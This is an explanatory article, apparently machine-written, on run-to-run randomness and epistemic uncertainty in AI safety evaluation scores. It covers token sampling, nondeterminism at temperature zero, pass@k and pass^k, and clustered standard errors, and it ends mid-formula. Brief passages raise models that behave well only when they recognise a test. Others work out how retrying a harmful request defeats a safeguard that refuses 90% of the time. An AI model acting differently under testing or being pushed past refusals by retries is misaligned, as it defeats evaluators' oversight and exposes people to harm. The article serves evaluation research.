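# Run-to-run randomness and epistemic uncertainty in AI safety evaluation results

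## What an evaluation score leaves uncertain

Developers, government institutes and independent evaluators run AI safety evaluations to learn whether a model could cause serious harm. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw. Others measure propensity, meaning how likely a model is to deceive or sabotage when it has the opportunity. Most produce a numerical score, and a developer may release a model, add safeguards or hold it back depending on whether the score is above or below a threshold.

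Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks once each and succeeds on 20. Each task resembles a step in a cyberattack, and the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can do 30% of such tasks. The score is below that threshold, and so is the whole error bar, which a standard calculation puts at roughly 12% to 28%.

The score leaves open whether the model is below the line, for several reasons. On a second attempt the model might succeed on 17 tasks, or 24. The 100 tasks are a small selection of those that could have been written. A more skilful user might have got 35 successes from the same model, and the model might behave differently in real use. The error bar covers, at most, random variation between attempts and the selection of tasks, but not differences in user skill or in the model's behaviour outside the test.

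### Items, runs and estimands

Each of the 100 tasks is an item. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from a group of nine countries and the European Union, defines an item as an individual question or problem in an evaluation. A run is one complete attempt by a model at a task or test with all settings fixed: the same prompt, the same tools, the same limit on how long it may work. The plain case has 100 items and 100 runs, and ten attempts at each task would have made it 100 items and 1,000 runs. (Usage varies. The Network's own phrase "testing run" means a whole set of evaluations, and many people say "benchmark" for what the Network calls an evaluation.)

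The estimand is the quantity that an evaluator wants the score to estimate. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, adapted a framework for defining estimands from international guidelines for clinical trials. In their version, an evaluator defines an estimand by choosing a metric, the population of cases it applies to, a way of gathering and handling the data, and a way of combining the results into one figure. They criticize many evaluations for reporting a score on a dataset without stating what wider quantity it represents. They also show that a method can look sound and still fail at its intended use. In one simulation, a textbook technique for comparing two predictors of house prices estimated their errors almost exactly right on average, but it picked the worse predictor in about 75% of 50,000 repetitions.

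A score of 20 out of 100 can be used to estimate at least two different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The developer's promise concerned "such tasks", so generalized accuracy is presumably the relevant measure.

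How runs are combined also changes the quantity being estimated. Suppose two models both score 20 out of 100 on a single pass. One has a 20% chance of success on each attempt at any item, while the other always solves the same 20 items and never solves the rest. Under a measure called pass@10, each model gets ten attempts per item, and an item counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. The consistent model still solves 20. The erratic model solves about 89, since its chance of failing an item ten times in a row is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. The two models are very different for a defender worried about attackers who can retry as often as they like, but a single run per item cannot distinguish them.

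### Chance and ignorance

The erratic model displays run-to-run randomness: its outcomes vary when it repeats the same item under the same settings. This is a form of aleatory uncertainty, from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice. Uncertainty is aleatory when a given analysis treats it as chance in the system itself, which remains however much anybody learns. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek word for knowledge, is uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, and further evidence could reduce it. (Machine-learning authors usually write "aleatoric" for "aleatory".)

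Reliability engineers, who estimate how often bridges and machines fail, have distinguished these two kinds of uncertainty for decades. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, describe aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the observer who analyses it. Their example is wind on a building. The gusts are random, but the engineer estimates their strength and frequency from a limited record, so the description of the randomness is itself uncertain. A longer record improves the description but does not make the gusts any less random.

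An error bar shows how precisely an evaluation has estimated a model's success rate, not how random each run is, though the two are easily confused. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a task, and an evaluator who does not know this runs the task repeatedly. The standard error, which estimates how much the score would vary if the whole set of runs were repeated, is about 13 percentage points after 10 runs, 1.3 after 1,000 and 0.13 after 100,000. By then the evaluator knows the rate almost exactly, but the outcome of the next run is as random as that of the first, and it would be even if the evaluator knew the rate exactly.

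Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, make the same point with a grid that sorts uncertainty by source (statistical or systematic) and by nature (aleatoric or epistemic). They leave the "statistical aleatoric" box empty because statistical uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, while randomness in the process that generates the data does not. The shrinking error bar on an estimated rate, which people sometimes put in that box, is epistemic because it reflects uncertainty about a parameter, not the randomness of each event.

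An identity called the law of total variance shows how the two kinds add up in a prediction. Let *y* be the outcome of the next run, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let *p* be the unknown success rate. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}_{\text{aleatory}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatory term is how much outcomes vary from run to run at a given rate, averaged over the rates the analyst still considers possible. The epistemic term is how much those possible rates vary. With more runs, the epistemic term shrinks towards zero and the aleatory term approaches the run-to-run variation at the true rate.

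Epistemic uncertainty includes both sampling error and systematic uncertainty. Sampling error comes from having finitely many runs and items, and it shrinks as evaluators add more. Systematic uncertainty does not shrink with more data of the same kind. Haußmann and colleagues give the example of domain shift, where the conditions in which people use a result differ from those in which they collected the data.

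Systematic uncertainty in AI evaluation has several familiar sources. The International Network warns that weak elicitation, meaning poor prompting or badly chosen settings, can lead evaluators to underestimate what a model can do. A model that saw the test questions in training may score higher than it would on fresh ones. A model may also behave differently when cues reveal that it is being tested. Running each of the 100 tasks a thousand times with a poor prompt would give a precise estimate of how the model performs with that prompt, but the estimate could still understate what the model can do.

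| What is uncertain in the 100-task test | Kind | Do more runs on the same items reduce it? | Do more items of the same kind reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the next run succeeds, once the rate is known | Aleatory | No | No |
| The average success rate on these 100 tasks | Epistemic: sampling error | Yes | Not applicable: the items are fixed |
| The average success rate on all similar tasks | Epistemic: sampling error | In part | Yes |
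| The success rate with the best available prompting and tools | Epistemic: systematic | No | No |
| Behaviour in real use | Epistemic: systematic | No | No |

### Two models with the same 1% risk

The cause of uncertainty can make a practical difference even when the probability of harm is the same. Two hypothetical models illustrate this. Each has a 1% chance of doing something harmful the next time somebody uses it.

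With model A, each use has an independent 1% chance of a harmful act, and the developer knows this rate exactly. With model B, the developer gives 1% credence to the model always acting harmfully and 99% to it never doing so.

A and B are indistinguishable for a single use, because both have a 0.01 probability of harm and a total variance of 0.0099. In the equation above, all of that variance comes from the aleatory term for A and from the epistemic term for B.

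Over 1,000 uses, the expected number of harmful acts is 10 for both models, but A will nearly always produce between 4 and 17, while B will produce either none or 1,000. The chance that A produces none is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%, so the chance that it produces at least one is above 99.99%. For B, the chance of at least one is still 1%. If people can absorb and repair the harm, so that only the total matters, the expected count of 10 may be all a decision-maker needs. If a single harmful act would be a disaster, releasing A makes that disaster practically certain, while releasing B carries a 1% chance of it.

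Testing is also far more useful for model B than for model A. After one trial of B under realistic conditions, the developer's credence in "always" rises to 100% if the model acts harmfully and falls to zero if it doesn't. One clean trial of A changes nothing, because the developer already knew the rate and the next use carries the same 1% risk. Checking each use of A, or using it less, would help. The test of B must be well chosen, though. The model might behave well only when it recognises a test, and a clean result wouldn't rule that out if the developer forgot to list it as a hypothesis.

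The two models differ in whether their failures depend on each other. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), the standard reference on the subject in structural engineering, gives such dependence as the more important reason for distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent, and an analyst who mislabels it may miss the dependence. Model B's thousand uses share one unknown fact, so either all of them go wrong or none does. An analyst who treated B's 1% as an independent chance of failure on each use would conclude that disaster was nearly certain, when its probability is 1%. The opposite error, treating A's uses as if they all depended on one unknown fact, is more dangerous because it would put the probability of disaster at 1% when disaster is nearly certain.

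Software engineers have a published formula that contains both models. Certifiers of aircraft software face a requirement that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the whole lifetime of all aircraft of one type, which can mean a hundred million flights or more, while flight tests before certification may supply only about a thousand. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed an explanation of how certification can work at all under those conditions. Let *q* be the probability that the software contains no relevant fault, and let *f* be the chance of failure on each use if it does contain one. The probability of surviving *n* independent uses without failure is then

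$$P(\text{survive } n) = q + (1-q)(1-f)^n$$

As the number of uses *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first doesn't change, so *q* is a floor. Model A is the case where *q* is 0 and *f* is 0.01, so there is no floor. Model B is the case where *q* is 0.99 and *f* is 1.

Real systems presumably lie somewhere between these extremes. For example, we might have 90% credence that a model never misbehaves and 10% credence that it misbehaves on one use in ten. The chance of harm on the next use is again 1%, and the expected count over 1,000 uses is again 10, but the chance of at least one harmful act is now 10%. One clean trial barely lowers the 10% credence, but fifty lower it to about 0.06%. The three systems have the same average risk, but their chances of at least one incident are about 100%, 10% and 1%, and they need quite different amounts of testing.

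The formula's result is only as accurate as the value of *q*. Rushby and colleagues expected that value to come from the assurance work behind aviation standards, and they offered their account as a theory that needed experimental validation. In an earlier paper, *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) reserved the claim of possible perfection for extremely simple components that engineers had analysed extensively. For an ordinary component, which engineers presume to contain faults, they allowed only a claim of reliability.

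### Whether the distinction is real

Many people who use the words "aleatory" and "epistemic" doubt that they name two different things in the world. Someone who does not track a die's position and spin treats the roll as chance, for example, but someone who could track them would treat the same uncertainty as ignorance. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen make the distinction depend on the modeller, calling uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. Haußmann and colleagues make an exception for quantum events such as radioactive decay, where standard theory holds that no extra information would help. That exception is of little use to an AI evaluator, because much of a language model's randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, and someone who knew its starting value and every detail of the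 computation could in principle predict the run.

So the boundary between randomness and epistemic uncertainty depends on the analyst, and where it is drawn can affect results that people rely on. The US National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, part of a panel's review of guidance on earthquake hazard, compares two analysts' models of a region. One analyst represents earthquakes as occurring at random at a steady rate. The other represents them as coming from a number of faults whose positions and stresses are unknown. Their estimates of the average hazard are about the same, but the second analyst reports far more epistemic uncertainty and so draws much wider bands around the estimate. The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is ultimately epistemic, and it warned that any decision based on the bands depends on an essentially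 arbitrary modelling choice.

The panel also argued that the labels should not matter to a decision. Uncertainty about a coin flip is aleatory before the flip and epistemic afterwards, while the coin is still covered, but a rational person would not change a bet between the two moments.

Machine-learning researchers have made similar complaints in the last few years and added others. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) describes aleatoric uncertainty becoming epistemic when the model of analysis changes. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter for physicists, cautions that authors use the terms inconsistently and that the terms do not map clearly onto the concepts physicists use. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) considers a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to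 "always" and "never", the same pair as in model B. Two definitions of epistemic uncertainty, both with serious defenders, give very different results for this learner. Its epistemic uncertainty is as large as it can be if the term means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it means how many hypotheses remain.

The same review reports that Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve methods for splitting a network's uncertainty about its own predictions into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. With every method, the two parts had a rank correlation between 0.8 and 0.999, so they apparently measured much the same thing.

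That result counts against the methods, but it applies only weakly to evaluation scores. The methods have to infer both parts from a network's predictions, whereas an evaluator can run the model on the same item again and see what changes. NIST did a version of this with two reasoning tasks. A set of models averaged about 83% on each, but repeated runs showed different mixtures of variation. On word problems about small tables, the models were more consistent across attempts at the same question, but their performance varied more between questions. On a task about judging logical validity, the pattern was reversed.

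The dispute over definitions also doesn't change the arithmetic for model B. The chance of at least one harmful act in 1,000 uses is 1% whether its uncertainty is called maximal or minimal, because the calculation depends on which events occur or fail to occur together. The coin argument is correct for the same reason that models A and B are indistinguishable on a single use, because with one toss there is no second event for the first to depend on. The difference between a coin in the air and a covered coin matters a great deal if the bettor can bet on a thousand tosses or look under the hand before betting. The National Academies panel itself moved toward this view. It held that a decision should rest on the average hazard alone if that average will stay constant over the life of a project. Otherwise, the decision should account for how much of the total uncertainty later findings might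 explain, since a building that meets the current limit may need an expensive retrofit after new research.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, develop this idea into a general method. They call the usual division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty incoherent, because researchers use the two terms for many different mathematical quantities. They instead start from a decision and a loss, a number for how bad each outcome would be. A person's uncertainty is the loss they expect from the action that is best given their current beliefs. The reducible part is the amount by which new data would lower this expected loss on average, and the irreducible part is the rest.

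The method gives definite answers for both models without settling what randomness really is. Suppose that one or more harmful acts during the 1,000 uses cause a total loss of 100 units, and that holding the model back causes a loss of 5. For model A, the best action is to hold it back, and a trial beforehand would not change that, so all 5 units of loss are irreducible. For model B, the best action without a trial is to release it, for an expected loss of 1. A trial first would lead to release with no loss 99 times in 100 and to holding back once in 100, for an average loss of 0.05. The trial therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.95 units, which is the reducible part, and a developer should run it only if doing so adds no more than that amount of loss.

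The boundary between chance and epistemic uncertainty can change with the decision an evaluation is meant to inform. In the 100-task test, for example, an evaluator who wants to know the most that a skilled attacker could extract should treat the best prompt wording as an unknown to investigate. A company forecasting how often harm will occur among a million customers, each of whom will phrase requests differently, can reasonably treat variation in wording as chance. Both may start from the same 20 successes and publish different error bars, so a reader needs to know which decision each was for to compare them.

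*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds a third category, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether the variables and categories of an analysis are adequate. No choice of boundary removes this doubt. In the 100-task case, the question is whether success on separate steps of a cyberattack is a sensible measure of danger at all. This uncertainty falls under systematic uncertainty as defined above, and it is probably the hardest part to quantify, because the score and its error bar are both calculated on the assumption that the measure is sensible.

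## Why the same model gives different results on repeated runs

Some of the run-to-run randomness in a model's results arises because language models are designed to choose words partly at random. The rest comes from the computers that run the model, the tools and websites it works with, and the way small early differences can grow over a long task.

### Token sampling

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software then usually picks the next token by a random draw. If *z* is a token's score and *T* is a setting called temperature, the probability of token *i* is

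$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service model can look up an order, escalate the case, ask a question or deny the request. These options have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, respectively. At a temperature of 1, the model looks up the order 64% of the time and escalates 20% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of a lookup to 87%, while raising it to 2 reduces that chance to 45%. At temperature zero, the software takes the highest-scoring token instead of sampling, which is called greedy decoding.

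Each chosen token is added to the text the model uses to compute the next set of scores, so one different draw can change every later probability. The draws come from the pseudo-random number generator, whose starting value is called the seed. An evaluator can in principle reproduce a run exactly by fixing the seed and everything else about the computation.

### Variation at temperature zero

Repeated runs often differ even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw and so should give identical results. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that a Qwen model gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

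The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. The server would give the same answers again if it received the same set of requests, but no user knows what the others are sending, so the variation looks random to each user.

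Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded a case in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% on another. They ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For one model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, the standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of accuracy across the set-ups was about 9 percentage points on a small set of competition mathematics problems and about 1 point on a set of 500 problems. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps more digits, eliminated the spread on the small set and nearly eliminated it on the large one.

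There are now ways to remove the batch effect, but they slow the model down. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test, the same work took 42 seconds instead of 26. A later version reduced the slowdown to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that different types of processor can still give different results even with this fix. An evaluator who owns the hardware can therefore get repeatable output, but one who tests a model through a company's hosted service usually depends on what the company offers.

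### Tools, environments and early choices

Many safety evaluations test agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a command line. These tools add their own randomness. Hydari and Iqbal note that fixing the seed cannot keep a webpage unchanged or prevent a database request from timing out. Evaluators can remove some of this randomness by resetting the environment. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built Thinkingbox, a test of business tasks in which every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the same records. But the agent must also talk to a simulated customer whose replies can vary, so two attempts may still differ for reasons outside the agent.

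*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of how much agents vary between runs. It tests three models that anyone can download, Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2, on 500 software problems from the SWE-Bench-Verified benchmark. Each model ran in two different harnesses, the software that supplies a model's instructions and tools and controls its steps. Each pair of model and harness ran at its recommended temperature and at zero. Ten runs of each of these 12 conditions produced 60,000 attempts.

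The best and worst of the ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, depending on the condition. In one harness, for example, Qwen3-32B scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who ran two versions once each could easily mistake a difference of 2 or 3 points for progress. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a true difference of 2 points takes about nine runs of each version, and a difference of 1 point takes 36.

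Lowering the temperature from the recommended setting to zero did not reduce the spread between runs in any of the six pairs of model and harness. Token sampling may still contribute to the spread. Any one source of randomness is enough to make two runs diverge, so removing one while others remain may leave the spread almost unchanged.

Runs also diverged very early. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview's runs first differed at a median of the 5th token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature zero, both a tiny fraction of the way through the attempt. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a fault in the web framework Django. One run then continued with a plan to "search for" a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" the source. The first looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched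 a whole directory, read more of the code and fixed the problem.

The case shows how an early choice can decide the outcome of a long task, but not how often this happens. With random sampling, two runs will nearly always diverge within a few tokens, but they may still reach the same result. Devstral-2's runs also diverged early, yet in one harness it had an estimated 49% chance of solving a randomly chosen task in all five attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more on longer tasks because differences have more steps to build up over. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying task length.

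### Shifts in a whole run and noise on single items

Randomness can affect one item at a time or a whole run at once. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 500 items correctly, independently of the others. The result on a single item has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, but the average over all 500 has a standard deviation of only about 2.2 points because most of the noise cancels. If a server fault during one run lowers the chance on every item by 5 points, that shift doesn't cancel, however many items the test contains. The evaluator can detect it only by running the test again on another occasion.

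This difference matters for interpreting *ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten reasoning strategies on one model, and 12 models with one simple prompt. It used six benchmarks, generally with 30 runs of each combination, and divided the variance in item scores among its sources. Effects shared across a whole repeat accounted for 1.2% of the variance in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models. About a quarter (24.8% and 26.7%, respectively) remained unexplained after the analysis accounted for the benchmark, the system, the item, the repeat and the amount of text the model wrote.

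The 1% covers only shifts in a whole run, so rerunning a model may matter more than that figure suggests. If a system solves an item on some runs and fails it on others, and these changes are unrelated across items, the variation falls mostly in the unexplained quarter. The analysis had already accounted for how hard each item was for each system, so that quarter probably consists largely of run-to-run randomness on single items. Some of the variation may also come from grading, since one of the six benchmarks used a language model as a judge. Potatmitis and colleagues leave a breakdown of variance within each problem to future work.

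Random variation can be large on individual tasks even when it cancels out in the average. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports five runs of each of 50 tasks. Changes in opposite directions cancelled out in the average, but agents passed only 12 tasks in all five runs, out of 24 they passed at least once.

### Success in any run and success in every run

Pass@10, which separated the erratic model from the consistent one, is a case of pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Its counterpart, pass^k, is the probability that all *k* succeed. For a single item with success rate *p* and independent attempts,

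$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

| Success rate per attempt | Measure | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | pass@k | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 20% | pass^k | 20% | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 90% | pass@k | 90% | 99.999% | over 99.9999% |
| 90% | pass^k | 90% | 59% | 35% |

Pass@k suits most questions about misuse because an attacker trying to break into a computer system, for example, needs only one success. The measure is appropriate when failed attempts have few consequences for the attacker and the attacker can recognise a success. If each failure alerts the defender, or if the attacker can't tell a working recipe from a faulty one, pass@k overstates the danger.

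Pass^k suits questions about reliability, where somebody needs the model to succeed every time. It also applies to safeguards. A model that refuses a harmful request 90% of the time has a 35% chance of refusing it ten times in a row, so an attacker who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting it to comply at least once. The 30% threshold in the 100-task example is incomplete until the developer specifies how many attempts the model gets.

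For a whole benchmark, evaluators compute each measure for each item and then average the results. Averaging first would give a different answer because items differ in difficulty. Li, Ko and colleagues gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. If it had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would have solved only about 0.03% of them all 20 times, so its successes must have been concentrated in tasks that it almost always solved. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.7% of attempts, solving 89.4% of tasks at least once but only 10.9% all 20 times. Claude Opus 5's average success rate was about 15 points higher, but it solved more than four times as many tasks on every attempt.

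If an evaluator has *m* runs of an item and *c* of them succeeded, the usual estimate of pass@k is the share of all possible selections of *k* runs that contain at least one success:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

With two successes in ten runs, this gives 78% for pass@5. Putting the observed 20% straight into the earlier formula gives 67%, but that method underestimates pass@5 on average. The better estimate requires *k* to be no larger than the number of runs, so ten runs provide little direct evidence about an attacker who can make a thousand attempts.

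### What a fixed seed or an average conceals

An evaluator who fixes the seed and controls the computation can get the same score every time. This helps with finding bugs, but it repeats one random outcome without showing what the others would have been. If a model has a 20% chance of solving an item, about one seed in five will make it succeed on every rerun, and the rest will make it fail on every rerun. A hundred reruns with the same seed therefore provide no more information than one. Users of the released model will not all share the evaluator's seed. Potatmitis and colleagues left seeds unfixed partly for this reason, and partly because most of the companies whose models they tested offered no way to set one.

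Setting the temperature to zero can also change what a test measures. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks in one harness at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, while Devstral-2 scored almost the same at both. If a developer releases a model at a temperature of 1, a test at zero measures a different system, and for some models it will understate how well the model can perform for users.

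Averaging over many runs avoids these problems and gives a good estimate of the success rate per attempt. That may be all a company needs to forecast how many requests will fail in a month. But the average does not distinguish the erratic model from the consistent one. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who tested 14 models with five runs per task, explains why this matters. If a model fails on the same tasks every time, people can identify those tasks and take precautions, but they cannot if the failures change from run to run.

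The average is least informative about rare outcomes that people can seek out by trying again. Suppose a model gives dangerous help on 1% of attempts at some request. Ten test runs will show no such case about 90% of the time, and if one does appear, averaging that item with a hundred others means it barely changes the overall result. But an attacker who makes a thousand independent attempts is almost certain to succeed. Evaluators can preserve some of this information by publishing the number of successes and runs for every item, which lets readers calculate pass@k or pass^k for any *k* up to the number of runs.

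## How standard errors are computed and what they estimate

The error bar of 12% to 28% on the 100-task test comes from a short calculation that many evaluators now use in some form. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets it out for language models. The calculation assumes that the test items are a random sample from an infinite population of items that could have been used instead. The model's score on the test is then an estimate of its average score over that population.

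### The usual error bar

Let $s_i$ be the model's score on item *i*, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let $\bar{s}$ be the average over *n* items. If somebody drew a fresh set of items and ran the model again, the average would come out a little different. How different depends on the variance of single scores (the square of their standard deviation) and on how many of them go into the average. When the scores are independent, high and low ones partly cancel, and the variance of the average is the variance of a single score divided by *n*. The standard error is the square root of that:

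$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

The second form holds for scores of 0 or 1. For 20 successes in 100 it gives $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8/100}$, or 4 percentage points.

The central limit theorem lets us turn this standard error into a 95% confidence interval. Averages of many independent scores approximately follow a bell curve, however the individual scores are distributed, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The interval is therefore 20% plus or minus 7.8 points, or 12.2% to 27.8%. Halving its width takes four times as many items, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*.

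The 95% means that if many evaluators each drew their own 100 tasks and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025; CLT stands for central limit theorem) points out that people commonly read such an interval as having a 95% probability of containing the true value. Assigning that probability also requires a prior, meaning a view of which success rates were plausible before the test.

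### Items that come in groups

The formula assumes that the items are independent, but test writers often produce them in groups, such as several questions about one passage or several variants of one software flaw. If a passage confuses the model, the model will tend to fail all its questions together, and those errors don't cancel. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for the same problem. For each group *c*, the evaluator subtracts the overall average from each item's score and adds up the differences to get a total, $D_c$. Then

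$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

When items in a group tend to succeed or fail together, their differences from the mean score add up, which makes the clustered standard error larger than the usual one. If the grouping has no effect on the results, those differences partly cancel, and the clustered standard error is close to the usual one. If all the items in a group always succeed or fail together, each group counts as a single item.

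Miller computed the usual and clustered standard errors from the results of Anthropic models on three tests. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, 1.88 times on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in many languages, and only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading-comprehension test. A test with one ninth as many independent items would have a standard error three times as large. DROP and RACE-H both ask several questions per passage, so a test's format is a poor guide to how much the correction matters.

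Survey statisticians use a formula called the design effect for planning. If each group has *m* items and scores within a group have correlation $\rho$, grouping multiplies the variance of the average by $1+(m-1)\rho$. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this formula on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template generates many variants. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten templates of ten variants each. The usual 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates it contained the true score only about half the time. The correlation was 0.74, so by the formula, the standard deviation should grow by a factor of 2.8. The measured factor was about 3.5, because 100 templates were a large share of the available pool, which made the score on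 the broader test unusually stable.

The same formula can widen the interval for the 100-task result slightly or greatly, depending on how correlated the related tasks are. Suppose the tasks are ten variants of each of ten underlying flaws. Qiu found a correlation of about 0.04 between software tasks from the same code repository. At that value, the interval is 11% to 29%, and its upper end is still just below the developer's 30% line. At a correlation of 0.74, the upper end is about 42%, well above that line.

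Clustered methods are less reliable when a test has few groups, because they use those groups to estimate how much groups differ. Qiu computed intervals with the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% of the time with two code repositories, and never with one repository. Widening the usual interval using a value of $\rho$ from earlier results on other templates or systems brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%. A safety test built from four scenarios with 50 variants each would probably need similar outside information.

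### Differences between items and randomness within them

The variance of single scores mixes two things that the usual formula doesn't separate: some items are harder than others, and the model can succeed or fail on the same item from one run to the next. The law of total variance, which divided the uncertainty about a single next run into an aleatory and an epistemic part, separates these too. If $p_i$ is the model's success rate on item *i*, then

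$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{between items}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}_{\text{within items}}$$

The within-items term is run-to-run randomness. The between-items term adds to the error bar even if a model behaves identically on every run, because a different draw of items would have been easier or harder.

METR, an independent evaluator, measures how long a task AI agents can complete, with length defined as the time a human would need. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent's success rate on every task in the last group was 50%, its average rate over all the tasks is also 50%.

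| Tasks | Success rate $p_i$ | Squared distance from the average rate | $p_i(1-p_i)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved (one third) | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Never solved (one third) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sometimes solved (one third) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 |

Roughly two thirds of the variance lies between tasks and one third within them. Two simplifications bias this estimate in opposite directions. The first is that every task in the last group is assigned a 50% success rate. The real rates will vary, which moves variance from within tasks to between them. The second is that tasks the agent passed on every run are treated as always solved. METR's standard procedure is six runs per task, and a task with a true success rate of 80% would pass all six about 26% of the time, so some variance within tasks is missed.

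### What more runs can gain

If an evaluator runs each item *K* times and averages, only the within-items term shrinks. In Miller's analysis the variance of the score becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{K}\right)$$

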